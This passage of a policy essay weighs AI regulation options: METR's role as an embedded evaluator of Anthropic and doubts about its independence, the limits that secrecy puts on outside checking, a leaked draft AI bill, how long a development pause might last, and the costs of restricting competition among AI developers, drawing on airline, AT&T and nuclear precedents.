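Amodei's plan relies on evaluators such as METR working inside the companies, much as government supervisors do in some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also says that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That fits poorly with METR's October review, which criticised Anthropic even though the company could have vetoed its publication. But a bank can't veto its supervisor's findings, so Gyges is right that the comparison with banking makes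 the current arrangement look stronger than it is.

Secrecy makes independent checking harder. Anthropic didn't want to help other developers, so it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had seen that evidence, and government inspectors could see such evidence too. But other experts couldn't check the inspectors' judgement, and the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on emergency cooling improved only after outsiders could question its experts in public.

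Congress could give an AI regulator real power, but perhaps not enough. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026, and the safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

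A regime may also be hard to end. Airline controls lasted 40 years, and the subsidy for small-town flights outlived its expiry date by decades. An AI pause with a fixed end date could expire before the models were safe. If the pause instead lasted until developers proved their models safe, it might never end, because current tests can't prove that. A fixed date with the option of renewal seems the better compromise, since Congress would have to defend each extension.

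### Is competition a political choice?

People who want governments to shape the AI market often argue that competition depends on political decisions as well as technology. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) credits much of the internet's early openness to such decisions, including the 1956 settlement that opened AT&T's patents and the rules that gave others access to its network. It warns that a few companies are gaining control of the chips, models and other inputs that AI applications need, and calls for rules before their power becomes entrenched.

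US history supports the view that technology doesn't determine whether a government limits competition. Congress limited competition between airlines and later restored it, and the government let AT&T buy its rivals but broke the company up decades later. Technology did make some of these choices easier.

The precedents don't show that any one government could make the same choice for AI. The nuclear monopoly of 1946, the closest comparison, bound every American company but not the Soviet Union or Britain, and fear of foreign rivals helped end it. Congress could slow American AI developers and ban American businesses from using foreign models. But the ban would mainly protect American developers from competition, and the foreign models would be just as dangerous in other countries.

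### What it would cost

Customers would probably pay more if competition were limited. In 2025 OpenAI at first charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that customers fed into its o3 model, but only $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Developers with fewer rivals would have less reason to cut prices like this, and a regulator might not require them to, since the Civil Aeronautics Board kept airfares high.

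A pause would slow invention, as its supporters intend, but it would also delay useful discoveries such as new medicines. It could also delay safety research that depends on more capable models. A law could exempt some of that research, but developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary product work as safety research.

Today's leading AI companies would become harder to displace. If newcomers couldn't get a licence to build frontier models, existing licences could be very valuable, and the companies that held them would have both the money and the motive to keep the rules in place. Large fixed compliance costs could have a similar effect, even if the law let anyone apply for a licence.

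Limiting competition would also concentrate political power. If only a few companies could build the most capable AI, governments and other businesses would depend on them, and the officials who granted the licences could demand favours in return. City politicians who controlled franchises did this to electric companies. A six-month pause would give companies and officials much less time to exploit this power than a permanent licensing system that let only four companies build frontier models.
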